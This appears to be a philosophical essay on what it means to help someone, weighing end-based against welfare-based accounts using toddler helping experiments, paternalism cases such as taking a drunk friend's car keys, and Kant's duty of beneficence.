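Each child saw five of the ten problems in the helping version and the other five in the control version. In the helping version, the man looked only at the object for 10 seconds, then looked back and forth between the object and the child, and after 20 seconds mentioned the problem ("My marker!"). He never asked for help and gave no reward or praise.

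In six of the ten tasks, including all four in the table, the children did the useful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem. The other four tasks showed no reliable difference. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once in five attempts, which is a lenient standard. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at them.

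The control versions show that the children weren't just tidying up or playing fetch. The marker lay on the floor in both versions, but the man was trying to get it back in only one. This also means that the researchers had decided in advance that helping the man meant doing what he was trying to get done. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues observe that researchers who design such scenes often rely on their own intuitions about what helping is. The results therefore can't confirm the end-based view. Readers do accept the description "helped" without asking whether putting the magazines away was good for the man, which counts slightly in the view's favour.

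The same paper describes three human-raised chimpanzees who were given similar tasks with a familiar caretaker. When she was reaching for something, they fetched it 5, 10 and 9 times out of 13, compared with 0, 3 and 0 times in the control version. They did not reliably help when she faced an obstacle or used a method that failed. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes it unusually easy to see both the goal and how to help.

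### Help with a feeling

Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell (2010) compared instrumental and empathic helping in 65 children aged 18 or 30 months. In every task, the child could help an adult by handing her an object. In the instrumental tasks, the adult needed the object to complete an action. In the empathic tasks, the object would relieve a feeling, as a blanket does for someone who is cold. In a third set of tasks, which they called altruistic, the object belonged to the child. Michael and Székely (2017), in *Goal Slippage*, give the example of a favourite hairclip brought from home, which the child would have to give up for a while.

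The adult gave as many as eight cues, each more specific than the last. The early cues showed only that something was wrong, and the later ones made clear what she needed and how the child could help. A child who helped after one or two cues had therefore worked out most of this alone.

Both 18- and 30-month-olds helped readily in the instrumental tasks. The 18-month-olds found the empathic tasks harder and needed more explicit cues from the adult than the 30-month-olds did. Children of both ages found it hardest to help by giving up something of their own. The 18-month-olds rarely did so, and the 30-month-olds did so less often than they helped when they had nothing to give up.

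Handing over an object takes the same physical skill whatever the object is for, so a lack of skill can't explain the younger children's difficulty with feelings. An adult who reaches for a pen shows the child what would solve the problem, but when she shivers, the child has to work out that she is cold and that a blanket would warm her. The later cues removed this difficulty by making it plain that she wanted the blanket. A child who then brought it may only have been helping her get a blanket, without any thought of how she felt. Some of the empathic helping by the 18-month-olds may therefore have been instrumental helping.

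### Three things that can be wrong

Dunfield (2014), in *A construct divided*, proposes a typology based on the recipient's problem. Someone with an instrumental need can't complete an action, and the remedy is what Dunfield calls helping. Someone with an unmet material desire lacks a resource that another person has, and the remedy is sharing. The remedy for emotional distress is comforting. A child has to identify the cause of the problem to choose the right remedy. Dunfield gives the example of a crying person whose stomach is rumbling. They need food if they are crying because they are hungry, but they need comfort first if they are hungry because they were too upset to eat.

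Dunfield argues that these behaviours develop separately because they depend on different kinds of understanding. Children begin to fetch things for people soon after their first birthday. Sharing becomes more frequent and more spontaneous between 18 and 24 months, and comforting comes last. In one experiment that Dunfield describes, children of 18 and 24 months helped and shared when an adult needed it, but did nothing for an adult in distress. In another, children aged two, three and four were presented with four problems of each type. A child who responded to one case of distress tended to respond to others, but responding to distress did not predict how often the child helped with instrumental needs or shared.

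Paz and colleagues tested 151 Israeli children at 18 and 36 months and found that instrumental helping, comforting and sharing were modestly related at each age. Children's behavior at 18 months was also modestly related to their behavior at 36 months, even across types. They note that earlier studies had mixed results, which may be partly due to small differences in method. One or two staged accidents also give only a rough measure of how a child responds, and rough measures tend to make real connections look weaker than they are.

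Everyday problems also combine the types. In their reply to a critic of the typology, Beier and Dunfield (2018, in *Response*) mention someone who has lost a wallet. The owner wants it back and may well be upset, so anyone who finds it helps with both problems.

Dunfield uses "helping" for only one of the three types as a technical convenience, and doesn't claim that speakers would refuse to say that the person who brought the blanket had helped.

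### What moves a toddler to help

Rewards don't seem to explain why toddlers help. In *The Development of Altruistic Behavior*, Warneken (2013) describes experiments in which 18-month-olds helped no more often when an adult offered them a toy for helping, and toddlers went on helping when they had to leave a game or get past obstacles. In *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello report that rewarding 20-month-olds made them less likely to help afterwards. Parents commonly encourage and praise helping at home, as Michael and Székely point out, so toddlers may have had some training before they come to the laboratory. But researchers disagree mainly about what the children themselves are trying to achieve.

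Some researchers think that toddlers care about the person they help. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, used pupil size to measure arousal in 36 two-year-olds. The children saw a man drop the last can for a tower, or a crayon he was drawing with, and reach for it with mild distress. A third of the children could pick it up for him. Another third watched someone else pick it up while a parent held them back. The rest were also held back, and nobody helped him. Afterwards, the pupils of children who had seen him go without help were on average 11% wider than just before, compared with 4% for both the children who had helped and those who had watched someone else help.

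This is good evidence that the children weren't after credit, since seeing a stranger help calmed them just as much. Hepach and colleagues also conclude that the children were concerned for the man's welfare, but the measurements don't show that. Pupils widen with excitement of any kind, and an unfinished action may be unsettling to watch even for someone who doesn't care about the person performing it. Hepach and colleagues reply that toddlers are more likely to help people they feel sorry for, whereas a child who merely wanted actions finished should want them all finished equally. But a child could want actions finished in general and want it more when the person seems sad. The procedure is more telling, because when the man got his can or crayon back, he only looked at it, leaving the tower and the drawing unfinished. If the children wanted to see something completed, it must have been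 only the reach.

Michael and Székely develop the idea that toddlers want to see goals completed. In their model, a child who watches a woman reach for a pencil registers the outcome she is moving towards, the pencil in her hand. The child represents this as something to bring about, without marking it as *her* goal, and is then motivated to act on it like any goal of the child's own. They call this "goal slippage". It differs from catching the woman's goal like a yawn, which would make the child want the pencil too and keep it.

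The model and concern for the person predict different behaviour if the woman loses interest in the pencil. A caring child should stop, whereas a child whose goal has slipped should still want to put the pencil in her hand. Michael and Székely propose this as a test but don't report running it. They also admit that the model doesn't fully explain how a child picks out the right goal, since the same movement can serve different goals on different occasions. In *From Interest to Obligation*, Dahl and Paulus (2019) cite experiments that give the model some indirect support. Infants in some of these behaved helpfully towards inanimate figures, and in another, children of about 18 months helped a sad experimenter no more than one who showed no feeling.

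Dahl and Paulus think that the earliest helping comes from an interest in joining in. Infants enjoy give-and-take games, and handing an adult a dropped pen is much like taking a turn in one. They describe four phases. Infants first want to interact with people, and in their second year they also begin to prefer that other people's actions succeed. Late in the second year they show concern for how others feel, and at preschool age they begin to judge that people ought to help. Dahl and Paulus call helping in the first two phases "prealtruistic". They point out that one-year-olds often play instead of helping, even when the task is simple, and that those who help don't reliably comfort others.

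*Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* (Paulus, 2019) further supports a gradual change. In this experiment, 101 children chose between someone who needed help and someone who didn't. Children aged three and a half favoured the person in need, while those aged one and a half did not. This is a little surprising, because 18-month-olds did respond to need in the marker and cabinet tasks. Those tasks involved only one adult, however, and a toddler who can recognise an interrupted action may still not use it to choose between two possible playmates.

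Parents' reports also fit the idea that young children help in order to join in. Hammond and Brownell (2018), in *Happily Unhelpful*, surveyed more than 500 families with children aged one to four about nine common chores. Most parents said that their children's help was sometimes unhelpful, and they attributed it to various motives. Parents can see whether a child's help makes a chore take longer, but they can only guess at the child's motives. A wish for company can't be the whole explanation. Michael and Székely describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds helped just as much when the adult was out of the room. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), two-year-olds will also fix a problem for an adult who is facing away and doesn't yet know about it.

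The motives probably overlap, and they may change quickly between ages one and three. But whether a child has helped doesn't depend on the motive, just as it doesn't for the friend who hands Mara the can only to get back to sleep. Even Dahl and Paulus, who deny that the youngest helpers care about anyone's welfare, call what these children do helping.

Michael and Székely's test does show that the concept of helping someone with a goal requires serving a goal the person still has. Suppose the man gives up on the cabinet and sits down to read one of the magazines. A toddler who takes the magazine from him and puts it away is completing the action he began, but is no longer helping him.

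### Whether relief is one of a person's ends

The end-based view easily explains the magazines, but it is less clear which end a child serves by bringing a blanket to someone who is cold. If the cold person is already looking for a blanket, she is trying to get warm, and the child helps her do it. If she is just shivering, she may not be trying to get warm. On a strict version of the view, such as Bottazzi and Troquard's formula, the recipient must be trying, so a child who brings the blanket before she starts trying hasn't helped her. Yet most people would think this child more helpful than one who waited until she got up to look.

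As with the heart-attack patient, the end-based view can account for this kind of helping by counting what people want, as well as what they are trying to do, among their ends. Someone who is cold nearly always wants to be warm. Some philosophers even think a feeling is unpleasant because the person who has it wants it to stop. If they are right, anyone who relieves an unpleasant feeling gives the recipient something they want, and all empathic helping fits the end-based view. But the case of the striker and the fan still counts against widening ends in this way.

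Sadness is a harder case for the end-based view than cold, because it is usually about something. A woman whose dog has just died wants the dog back. She may not want to stop being sad, and might think less of herself if a cheerful film were enough to make her feel better that night. Suppose a friend visits and listens to her stories about the dog, and this makes the evening easier to bear. The friend has surely helped her, but hasn't brought the dog back. A defender of the end-based view can say that she wanted company, or wanted the evening to be bearable. That may well be true, and we could check by asking, for example, whether she had hoped someone would come. But if our only reason for thinking she wanted these things is that the visit helped, the view no longer explains why it helped.

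The welfare-based view needs no such step. A person who is warm instead of cold, or less miserable than before, is to that extent better off. Hedonists would agree, and a list of the things that are good for people would surely include relief from misery. Only a desire theorist has to ask whether the person wanted it. Relief can do harm later, as when someone drinks to forget, but the blanket doesn't. The dropped marker fits this view less well. Getting it back presumably does the man some good, but he might have been just as well off without it, and we can say that the child helped him without knowing which is true.

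Dunfield's typology contains the same division. In two of its three kinds of trouble, the blocked action and the unmet desire, someone isn't getting what they are trying for or want, while the third, distress, is about how someone feels. But the adults in the experiments behave like people who would welcome the blanket, so the experiments can't show whether relief counts as help because people want it or because it is good for them. The evidence on empathic helping is therefore consistent with both views, provided that the end-based view counts wanted states as ends.

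### Why the earlier kind need not be the core

Children fetch markers before they comfort people, and this order can be explained by the difficulty of the tasks. Children can read a goal from the direction of a reach, but to relieve distress they must usually work out its cause and think of a remedy. The cues in the experiment by Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell made the empathic tasks easier by supplying this information. This explanation is simpler than supposing that furthering a goal is the original idea of help and that relieving distress is a later extension. Children could learn the easier kind of help first even if neither kind were more basic.

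The order isn't even the same for all children. Dunfield describes a study of children with autism, aged just under four on average, who responded to unmet desires and distress but not to instrumental needs. If the first helping behaviour to appear determined what "help" means, these children would grow up with a different concept of help from everyone else's, which is hard to believe. They may have had trouble recognising the blocked goal or been less inclined to interact with the adult, and either would affect their behaviour without changing what counts as help.

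Weak correlations between fetching and comforting are also poor evidence that "help" has two meanings. They suggest that the two behaviors depend partly on different skills and motives, but one term can still cover both, just as "making food" covers cooking and baking even though many good cooks are poor bakers.

How children use the word "help" once they are old enough to say it is more relevant than how they behaved at 18 months. In *Young Children's Conceptualisations of Kindness*, researchers asked children for examples of kindness. A boy called Jack said that his brother "helps me with maths", and a girl called Sophie suggested "help people when they get hurt" as a title for another child's drawing. Examples of kindness can't show everything these children would call help, but Jack and Sophie used the same verb for schoolwork and injuries without explaining it.

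## Helping people against their wishes or without any aim of theirs

People who are hurt, cold or stuck usually welcome help. The end-based view faces a harder test when the recipient objects to what the helper does, or has no wishes in the matter. Suppose Owen has drunk seven pints at a party and is about to drive home. His friend Priya takes his car keys and won't give them back, however much he shouts. An opponent of the end-based view can argue as follows:

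1. By taking the keys, Priya helps Owen.
2. Taking the keys furthers no end that Owen has.
3. Therefore, it is possible to help someone without furthering any of their ends.

The conclusion follows from the premises and contradicts the end-based view, so a defender of that view has to reject a premise. Drunk drivers also endanger other people, which may be much of why we approve of what Priya does. To exclude that reason, suppose Owen lives at the end of an empty farm track beside a river, and nobody else could get hurt.

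### Whether taking the keys counts as help

A defender might grant that losing the keys was good for Owen but deny that Priya helped him. If a thief steals a smoker's last packet of cigarettes, the smoker's lungs benefit that evening, but it would be absurd to say that the thief helped him. Priya has a kinder motive than the thief, but motives don't decide whether an act is help. So the defender can say that if the thief didn't help the smoker, Priya didn't help Owen.

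An answer on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers take questions from the public, distinguishes two uses of "help". To help someone can mean to intervene in their situation with the intention of improving it, or it can mean actually to improve it, as when people say that a punishment helped an offender. The theft helps the smoker only in the second sense, and "losing his cigarettes helped him" is less odd than "the thief helped him". Priya intends to improve Owen's situation and does, so she helps him in both senses.

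The same answer describes a frail man struggling to get out of a wheelchair who says "please don't help me, I want to do this on my own." Like the walker whose friend moved his tent into her pack, he objects to the help but wants the result, so anyone who lifts him still furthers one of his ends. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reviews research on unrequested help, which can feel intrusive and lower the recipient's opinion of the helper. A worker who resents such help probably still wants the work finished, so neither example shows that an act can help someone without furthering one of their ends.

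Psychologists mostly assume that interventions like Priya's are a form of helping. Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025), in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes*, write that a parent who fastens a protesting child's seatbelt is "surely" acting prosocially. They think the recipient can't be the judge of whether an act was beneficial, because the child sees no benefit in the seatbelt. They also find an objective standard hard to apply, since an unhealthy snack relieves hunger now and harms health later. They settle on whether the act was intended to benefit someone. This makes fastening the seatbelt prosocial almost by definition, so their verdict is weak evidence about what the word "help" means.

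*Individual vs. Joint Perception* (2021) defines paternalistic helping as doing what the helper thinks is good for the recipient, even if the recipient doesn't want it. Its example is stopping a friend from performing. But if the friend sings well and the helper is a poor judge of music, the friend misses the performance and gains nothing, so "helping" describes only what the helper thought he was doing.

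Priya is not mistaken about Owen. People might more readily say that she stopped him or looked after him than that she helped him. Still, few would correct Owen if he thanked her for her help the next day. The premise that she helped him is probably true, though less certain than the claim that she did him good.

### Whether Owen has an end that it serves

Owen presumably wants to stay alive, even if he isn't thinking about it at the party, since people want many things they aren't thinking about. On other days he wears a seatbelt and looks before he crosses the road, which is evidence that he wants to stay alive. So a defender needn't infer the wish from the fact that taking his keys helped him. If he has this wish, taking his keys furthers one of his ends, and the second premise is false.

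He also wants to get home, and he is wrong about whether he can drive there safely. To that extent Priya is like the passer-by at Mill's bridge, who corrects a mistake about the means. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a philosophical model of how AI systems can benefit or fail people, describes justified paternalism in similar terms. On this account, the helper steps in because what the recipient is doing no longer fits his own well-informed and considered values. She brings about what she thinks is best for him in light of those values, so this kind of paternalism is a way of serving his ends.

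A much weaker reply is that Owen will wake up, remember the river and be grateful, so Priya served an end he was going to have. But an end he will have tomorrow is not one he has tonight. If he wakes with no memory of the evening and nobody tells him about it, he never approves of what she did, yet she has helped him just as much. Interference can also produce the approval. A recruit whom a cult keeps away from his family may come to be glad of it, but that doesn't mean the cult helped him. And if Owen does thank Priya, he thanks her because she helped him, so his gratitude can't be what made her action helpful. It may be good evidence of what he wanted all along, but then the end she served was his standing wish to live.

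A relationship can also give someone a relevant end. In *How Relationships Mitigate Paternalistic Complaints (When They Do)*, Munch and Midtgaard (2026) compare two cases in which Marc hides a bottle opener from someone who drinks too much. In one case the drinker is a stranger in a park, and in the other she is his partner, Sarah. Munch and Midtgaard argue that people in close relationships jointly commit to goals, some of them quite vague, and that this can make Marc's interference consistent with Sarah's own will. The stranger has made no such commitment with Marc.

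They want to explain why Sarah has less to complain about, not whom Marc helps. But they write that he acts "to help Sarah reduce her alcohol consumption", while in the stranger's case he only hopes to prevent more drinking. The difference in wording may be accidental, but it would be odd to say that Marc helped the stranger cut down, because that suggests the stranger was trying to.

### The overlap between welfare and ends

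The reply about Owen's wish to live can be put in a general form, the overlap reply:

1. Nearly everyone wants to fare well.
2. Whatever makes a person better off furthers that end, if they have it.
3. So, for nearly everyone, whatever makes them better off furthers one of their ends.

If this is right, most everyday examples of doing people good can't refute the end-based view, even when the recipient objects. The friend who pours away Mara's drink, the person who refuses to lend to the gambler and Priya all further an end that the recipient has. But if nearly every benefit also serves an end, these examples can't show whether an act helps because it benefits the recipient or because it serves one of their ends.

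The second step is also open to doubt, because people want to fare well according to some idea of what that involves. A monk may want a good life and believe that comfort would spoil it. Suppose he is wrong, and a visitor makes him better off by replacing his straw mat with a mattress. By the second step, the visitor has furthered the monk's end of faring well, though the monk would say the visitor had ruined his attempt at a good life. A defender who agrees that the visitor furthered this end has to describe it in terms the monk rejects. That comes close to counting what the monk would want if he knew better, which the end-based view can't allow.

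### People who put something else first

The overlap is less useful to a defender of the end-based view when someone knows the facts and ranks a project above their health. For example, a novelist with a serious lung disease knows that writing through the winter will probably shorten her life, but she would rather finish the book. Her brother hides the manuscript until spring, and she rests and gets stronger. She does want to be healthy, so he has furthered one of her ends. If furthering any end counts as help, then almost any interference is help, since most people have competing ends. A stricter version of the view would weigh a person's ends as that person ranks them. On that version the brother hasn't helped her, and the overlap reply fails, because protecting her health at the expense of the book doesn't serve her ends on balance.

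This would refute the stricter version only if the brother had clearly helped her. She would say that he had stopped her from working, and many listeners would agree, perhaps because finishing the book is part of what makes her life go well. In that case, the welfare-based view could agree too. A hunger striker is a clearer example. He has weighed his life against his cause and put the cause first. If doctors feed him by force, he survives, and we can grant that surviving is better for him. The doctors plainly kept him alive, but saying that they "helped him" sounds like an official defence of the force-feeding. Our hesitation to call it help counts somewhat in favour of the end-based view.

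In other cases, the recipient has no competing project. A severely depressed man may stop caring about anything, including whether he gets better. His sister brings him soup, opens the curtains and drives him to a clinic, where he swallows the tablets because refusing would take more effort. A month later he begins to recover. Both the tablets and his sister have helped him, and we can say so without first establishing that he wanted the misery to stop. A defender of the view that helping means serving the recipient's own ends can say that he must have wanted this, and often that will be true.

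His case is a better counterexample than the car keys because it doesn't depend on overruling anything he wants. People seem reluctant to call an act help when the recipient has a considered wish against it, but not when the recipient merely has no wish for it.

### Newborns and the unconscious

Newborn babies have no wishes about most of what adults do for them. They turn towards a breast and cry when they are hungry, so someone who feeds them arguably serves an end of theirs. But many also develop jaundice, and nurses treat the worse cases by putting the baby under blue light. The baby doesn't know it has jaundice and, if it wants anything, may want to be picked up. We would still say that the light helped the baby, and that the nurse who noticed its yellow skin helped too.

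A passer-by who finds an abandoned baby and wraps it in a coat is helping, so a defender can't explain every case like the nurse's by saying that the person is really helping parents who want a healthy child. The defender also can't rely much on the ends the child will have at twenty. Those ends don't exist yet, just as Owen's gratitude doesn't exist on the night of the party, and some babies whom nurses help will die before they have them.

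The defender might instead restrict the view to people who already have relevant ends. The newborn would then no longer be a counterexample, but the defender would have to give up the claim that helping a person always furthers some end of theirs. The restriction would also mean that the requirements for helping a child change at some point in early life, and the way people talk about helping babies and older children shows no such change.

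Unconscious adults are different, because they had ends before they lost consciousness. *Beneficent Intelligence* describes a widely accepted rule that anyone deciding for a person who can't understand the situation should try to choose as that person would have, given the goals and values the person had expressed. The rule gives priority to a person's ends when they are known. But a newborn has expressed no goals or values, and a rescuer who restarts a stranger's heart has helped him even though there is rarely time to find out what his are.

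Now suppose the stranger carries a card refusing blood transfusions on religious grounds. A surgeon reads it, gives him blood anyway, and he lives. The patient is no more aware of what is happening than he was without the card. But whether the surgeon helped him is now disputable, as it was with the hunger striker, because he has a known wish against the treatment.

Some definitions of helping from social psychology easily cover the newborn. Bottazzi and Troquard quote an encyclopedia that defines it as "providing aid or benefit to another person". Troquard quotes another definition, in which a helping action gives someone a benefit or improves their well-being, before turning to the formula that requires the recipient to be trying to do something. Because the encyclopedia says "aid or benefit", its definition covers benefiting someone without aiding any project of theirs, as with the baby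 under the lamp, as well as aiding someone without benefiting them.

### Helping people harm themselves

A drinker's hands shake so badly that he can't open a bottle of whisky, so his neighbour opens it for him. She has helped him open it and helped him drink, but most people would hesitate to say that she has helped *him*. The end-based view gives no obvious reason to hesitate, since he wanted the whisky and got it.

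Moral disapproval can't be the whole reason. *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality* notes that people may find it repugnant to help someone cheat or steal, but "help" is still the word for it. Troquard likewise counts gangsters as behaving prosocially towards one another when they assist one another's goals. If one burglar holds the ladder and the other climbs it and gets away with the silver, we can say that the first helped the second, without having to specify "helped him climb". The obvious difference is that the burglar profits, while the drinker is worse off.

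A defender can reply that the whisky frustrates the drinker's other ends, such as keeping his job, so the neighbour hasn't served his ends on balance. This is true of most drinkers, but not of a man who has resolved to drink himself to death and has no other plans. A woman who keeps him supplied serves his ends as he ranks them, yet it is still hard to say that she helped him. Similarly, everyone can agree that a doctor who supplies lethal drugs at a patient's request helped her die, and that she wanted to die. But only people who think she was better off dying will readily say that he helped *her*, so the disagreement over whether he did seems to be about her welfare.

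But the short form, "helped him", doesn't always depend on welfare. "He couldn't get the cap off, so she helped him" sounds normal, even if the cap is on a whisky bottle, because the first half of the sentence gives the task. People hesitate when the context doesn't show what the help was for, and then they take "helped him" to be about how his life is going. The welfare-based view can't easily explain why the sentence about the cap is true, and the end-based view can't easily explain the hesitation. The two-sense view can explain both, and so can a single broad meaning that the context makes more specific.

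### Chocolate, fruit snacks and carrots

Five-year-olds sometimes override what another child wants. In a 2016 study by Martin and colleagues, each participant watched a recording of another child on a laptop, supposedly live from a different room. Boys saw a child called Benjamin and girls saw one called Simone. When the experimenter held up chocolate and fruit snacks, Benjamin said he wanted the chocolate. Later his mother came in and reminded him that chocolate always made him really sick, and he agreed. In the control version, she mentioned only that he had been sick the week before. After she left, the participant chose one snack to send him.

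In a second experiment, the alternative was carrots. The table includes an extra control group, in which the child on the screen asked for carrots.

| Alternative to chocolate | Snack the recipient wants | Does chocolate make the recipient sick? | Children who sent chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit snacks | Chocolate | Not mentioned | 15 of 20 |
| Fruit snacks | Chocolate | Yes | 5 of 20 |
| Carrots | Chocolate | Not mentioned | 17 of 20 |
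| Carrots | Chocolate | Yes | 15 of 20 |
| Carrots | Carrots | Not mentioned | 5 of 20 |

This tests overriding a want, whereas the task with the cup with a hole in it tested correcting a request. Benjamin knew chocolate made him sick, had never said he wanted to avoid being sick, and presumably wanted the chocolate just to eat it. Martin and colleagues compare this to a child asking for a working lighter to play with. An adult who offers a toy instead is trying to prevent a burn, which isn't a goal the child has expressed.

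An end-based explanation is still possible. Most children hate being sick, so Benjamin probably had a standing wish to avoid it, whether or not he said so. Neither fruit snacks nor carrots would make him sick, but carrots are hardly a treat. The participants may have been looking for the snack that satisfied most of what he wanted, or they may have been weighing his pleasure against his sickness as parts of his welfare. Martin and colleagues say the participants balanced the sickness against his desire for something tasty, which fits either account. Results from the group that met a child who wanted carrots show that participants weren't simply sending what they liked themselves.

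The children's explanations don't settle it. Of the 15 who sent fruit snacks instead of the harmful chocolate, only four mentioned that the recipient might get sick. Three said that the recipient wanted the fruit snacks, although nearly all the children in the experiment could recall which snack the recipient had asked for. Martin and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid blame, or expected more gratitude from a child who stayed well. The children also had to send one of the two snacks, so they couldn't simply refuse. The results show what they were willing to do for Benjamin, but since nobody asked them which snack would be more *helpful*, we can't tell what they would call helping him.

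### How adults weigh long-term harm

Adults may also hold back when giving someone what they ask for could harm that person. In *Empathy and Helping*, Sibicky et al. (1995) introduced 84 participants to someone who was distressed over an anagram task and asked for hints. They told some participants to imagine how this person felt and others just to observe, and they warned half of all participants that too many hints could do the person long-term harm. The warning led those who had imagined the person's feelings to give fewer hints, but it made no difference among those who had only observed.

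This result fits *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), which traces empathic concern to seeing someone in need and valuing their welfare for its own sake. But, as with refusing Mara the can, counting hints can't show whether people who withhold them think of this as helping.

How well people think paternalism works also depends on whose choices it restricts. In an example from Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping*, a homeless person and a friend each ask you for a few dollars to buy lunch. You could give either of them the money or part of your sandwich, but you may doubt that the homeless person would spend the money wisely. In *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*, Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017) studied this difference by showing participants pairs of policies. One policy in each pair restricted people's choices, such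 as a ban on very unhealthy restaurant dishes, and the other left the choice to them, such as a rule that restaurants must print calorie counts. Participants picked the one they thought would be more effective. The table shows the average number of restrictive policies they picked.

| Participants | Number of pairs | For themselves | For other adults | For middle-school children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
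| 162 US adults | 5 | 1.77 | 2.36 | – |
| 98 US adults | 5 | 1.58 | 2.58 | – |
| 288 US employees | 6 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 3.89 |
| 150 students | 7 | 3.28 | 3.57 | 5.09 |

In all four experiments, participants thought restrictions would work better for other adults than for themselves, though the difference was small among the students. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to people's belief that they have more self-control and better judgement than others. In another experiment, people rated restrictive policies against obesity as more effective for themselves just after Thanksgiving dinner than just before.

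These findings are about which policy works, not whether it helps someone who doesn't share its aim. Schroeder and colleagues call a policy paternalistic if it restricts choice, but many people subject to such a policy may share its aim. Someone who wants to save for retirement but keeps putting it off may be glad of a compulsory pension. Imposing one on someone who would rather spend the money now is closer to Priya's taking the keys, but the experiments didn't separate these two cases.

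No study seems to have asked adults directly whether overriding someone's wishes for their own good counts as helping them. The nearest research on adults is about whether people see helpful side effects as intentional, as in Knobe's story of the chairman and the environment. According to *Action, Attitude, and the Knobe Effect*, these judgements depend on the attitude the agent expresses, not on how good the side effect is compared with the agent's main goal. In four experiments, Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2021), in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, found that people interpret questions about intentional helping and intentional harming differently. When a side effect is helpful, they often take the question to be about why the agent acted.

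Answers to "Did Priya help Owen?" could be misleading in the same way. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking separately about her motive, whether the act was good for him and whether she helped him, and by varying whether he wanted to live. They should probably also ask some people to imagine being Owen. Schroeder and colleagues' findings suggest that people may be more likely to see taking someone else's keys as help than having their own taken.

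## The duty of beneficence and whose idea of the good it serves

Whether Priya should have taken Owen's keys is a separate question from whether taking them helped him, and moral philosophers mostly ask the first kind of question. Murphy (2020), in *Help and beneficence*, for instance, asks whom we are morally required to help and how much we must sacrifice for them. Both of Murphy's questions assume that we can already recognise help.

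A theory of how people ought to help differs from a theory of what helping is, because there may be good reasons not to help. "You helped the burglar, and you shouldn't have" is a sensible reproach. So if a philosopher's criticism of a helper amounts to "You helped him, but you shouldn't have" or "You helped him, but you went about it badly", it concerns the ethics of helping, not the concept. It is evidence about the concept only if the complaint is that the recipient got no help at all, and if we can't attribute that complaint to disapproval of the helper's manners or morals.

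### Kant on other people's happiness

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argues that everyone has a duty to make other people's happiness one of their own ends. He holds that nobody has a duty to pursue their own happiness, because people do that anyway. Nobody has a duty to perfect other people either, because a person's perfection consists in setting their own ends by their own idea of duty, and nobody else can do that for them.

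In *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, Baron and Fahmy collect passages in which Kant says whose idea of happiness a helper should follow. Kant leaves it to other people to decide what belongs to their happiness. He describes the duty to love one's neighbour as a duty to make other people's ends one's own, provided these are not immoral. He also writes that, except with young children and the insane, he can benefit someone only according to that person's concept of happiness, not by forcing a gift on them.

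Baron and Fahmy think Kant's duty of beneficence covers people who need help with a personal project, as well as people in emergencies. Kant sometimes says that beneficence is for people "in need", which might suggest only emergencies, but he often states the duty without mentioning need. He also thinks a person's happiness depends on their own choices, including their career and hobbies.

The duty therefore looks like the end-based view stated as a command. But it is narrower than helping, because it excludes immoral ends, and a man who holds the ladder for a burglar still helps him. In the remark about forced gifts, Kant writes that he *cannot* do good to another adult by his own concept of happiness. This sounds like a claim that doing good to people simply means following their concept of happiness, but Kant thinks we can do good to a newborn, who has no such concept. His restriction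 for adults must therefore have some other source.

The requirement to serve the recipient's own ends may come from respect for people who can run their own lives, or from Kant's account of happiness. Baron and Fahmy point out that Kant sometimes defines happiness as the satisfaction of a person's inclinations and sometimes as a lasting satisfaction with one's state. On either definition, a gift that leaves the recipient dissatisfied hasn't made them happy, whatever the giver thinks. But this is a claim about welfare, so a defender of the welfare-based view could accept it.

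### Declining and substituting

Kant allows a helper to refuse people things they think will make them happy, if the helper disagrees and they have no right to demand them. Suppose a young man asks his aunt for money to buy a motorbike, and she thinks he will soon be bored with it. She may refuse, unless the money is his and she is only looking after it. But she may not force him to take piano lessons he doesn't want and consider this a benefit to him.

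Baron and Fahmy describe a further option, in which a helper chooses which of someone's ends to promote by considering which are likely to make that person happy. If the nephew also wants to learn welding, his aunt can refuse him the motorbike and pay for a welding course.

| What the aunt does | Does Kant allow it? | Has she helped him? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the motorbike | Yes | Yes, to get a motorbike |
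| Refuses and gives him nothing | Yes | No |
| Refuses, but pays for the welding course he also wants | Yes | Yes, to learn welding |
| Makes him take piano lessons he doesn't want | No | Disputed |

The aunt's opinion of what is good for her nephew can thus give her a reason not to serve one of his ends, but not a new end to serve on his behalf. This asymmetry is justified because if she declines to help, he loses only her assistance. He keeps his plan and can save up or ask his uncle. The piano lessons would also take up his Saturdays and replace his judgement about his own life with hers.

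Permission to decline doesn't determine whether declining helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism describes a mother who thinks her advice would do her adult son good but keeps quiet because she feels it isn't her place to interfere in his affairs. Her restraint has a moral motive but isn't altruistic. If he then decided badly, as she feared, it would also be odd to say that her silence helped him.

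Kant describes one kind of restraint that is for the other person's sake. He counts people's moral wellbeing as part of their happiness, so he thinks we should avoid tempting them into things their conscience could later trouble them for. If a friend picks fights when drunk, not bringing him wine may spare him some remorse. Even here the standard is partly the friend's own, because the remorse would come from his own conscience.

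### Acting in someone else's place

Barbara Herman, a leading interpreter of Kant's ethics, at first gave needs a larger role. In *Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons* (1984), Herman argued that the strictest duty of aid concerns "true needs", the things people must have to go on setting and pursuing ends at all. Pulling a child out of a pond falls under this duty, while helping a neighbour choose curtains is only a kindness. Herman took these needs to be much the same for everyone, since nobody can rationally give up the conditions for having any ends. This fits poorly with Kant's own remark that each person must determine what their true needs are. Herman's distinction is also between help we owe and help we don't, so helping the neighbour choose curtains still counts as help.

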